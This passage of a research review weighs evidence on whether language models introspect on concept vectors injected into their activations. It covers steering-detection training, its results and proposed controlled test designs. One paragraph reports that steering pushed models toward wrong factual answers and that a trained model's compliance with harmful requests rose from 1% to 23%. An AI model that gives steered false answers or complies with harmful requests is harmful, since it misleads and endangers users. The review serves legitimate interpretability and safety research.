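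These were ordinary questions about the model, but the result points to a problem with tests of injected concepts. If an arbitrary change to the activations can suppress a trained denial, an injection could make a model more willing to claim a "thought" even if it hasn't detected one. Clean trials can't show this effect because they leave the activations unchanged.

### Teaching models to report steering

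Models can also be trained to detect injected concepts. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven chat models to report whether a vector had been injected and which concept it stood for. On 121 concepts left out of training, detection rates across the models rose from 0–8.1% to 43.3–95.5%, with no false alarms on clean inputs. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, also named 71.2% of the concepts correctly. An injection therefore leaves enough information for a model to report it, but this is not evidence that untrained models use that information.

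Clean trials proved essential when the pair varied the layer. When training and injection both took place at a layer a quarter of the way through Gemma 2 9B, the model reported an injection on every clean trial.

They also tested the usual Gemma detector on vectors built by other methods, all rescaled to the same length:

| How the vector was built | Cosine with the CAA vector | Detection |
|---|---|---|
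| CAA, as in training | 1.000 | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 0.856 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.699 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.287 | 1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.241 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.002 | 0% |

Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that the model learned to detect particular directions rather than anomalies in general. Training explains the result for random vectors, because one training example in eight contained a random vector and the correct response was to reject it. The vectors from principal component and discriminant analysis are better evidence, since neither kind appeared in training. But the model learned this selectivity, so the result can't show that Opus 4.1, or any other model without this training, is selective in the same way.

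Detecting the injection did not help the models resist it. When the researchers steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave the intended wrong answer 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points more often than the originals. Part of this difference comes from how the answers were scored. At high steering strengths, the original models often produced garbled text, which counted as a failure of steering, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Training also affected the models' behaviour without steering. After training, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1%, and Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%.

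### What would settle the dispute

Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reproduced the published set-ups on a wide range of models and tested how much of the apparent introspection the rival explanations could account for. The review calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that these explanations account for much of it. It also points out that outsiders cannot test the most plausible candidates for introspection, because they can send prompts to Claude but can't add a vector to its activations.

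Shiller therefore leaves it to researchers with access to show that their models are different. This is fair, although failures in open models are weak evidence about Opus 4.1, because even among the Claude models, only Opus 4 and 4.1 stood out in Lindsey's main experiment. All these models are more than a year old, so neither side's published figures cover the strongest current models.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) proposes a design that combines most of the missing controls. It compares a model's reports on concept injections with those on sham trials, where nothing is injected, and on trials with random vectors that have the same impact on the model. A separate observer tries to work out from the visible text alone what was injected. The design also uses a model trained to report injections to check that the test can detect the ability, and a linear probe to check that the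 information is present in the activations.

The case for a real ability would be strong if a model with no training on the task could name or locate injections after the experimenter had removed the vector, and did so more often than the observer. Its reports would also have to stay rare with random vectors of equal impact, with unusual text in the prompt, and on control questions with the same starting odds. If random vectors produced just as many reports, with names no better than guesses, the model would only be detecting a disturbance. If answers to the control questions also shifted just as much, it would be doubtful that the model was detecting even a disturbance.

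Song, Lederman and colleagues set a stricter standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They require a process that gives more reliable information about a model's internal states than an outsider could get with the same or less computation. A probe that used no more computation than the model's own reports and found injections more reliably would therefore count against introspection, even if every report were correct. The test would also have to cover natural states, since ordinary conversations don't involve injected vectors.

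The first part of this would not require Anthropic to release Claude's weights. Outside researchers could choose the concepts, control vectors and scoring rules in advance, and Anthropic could run the trials and return every answer, including the garbled ones.
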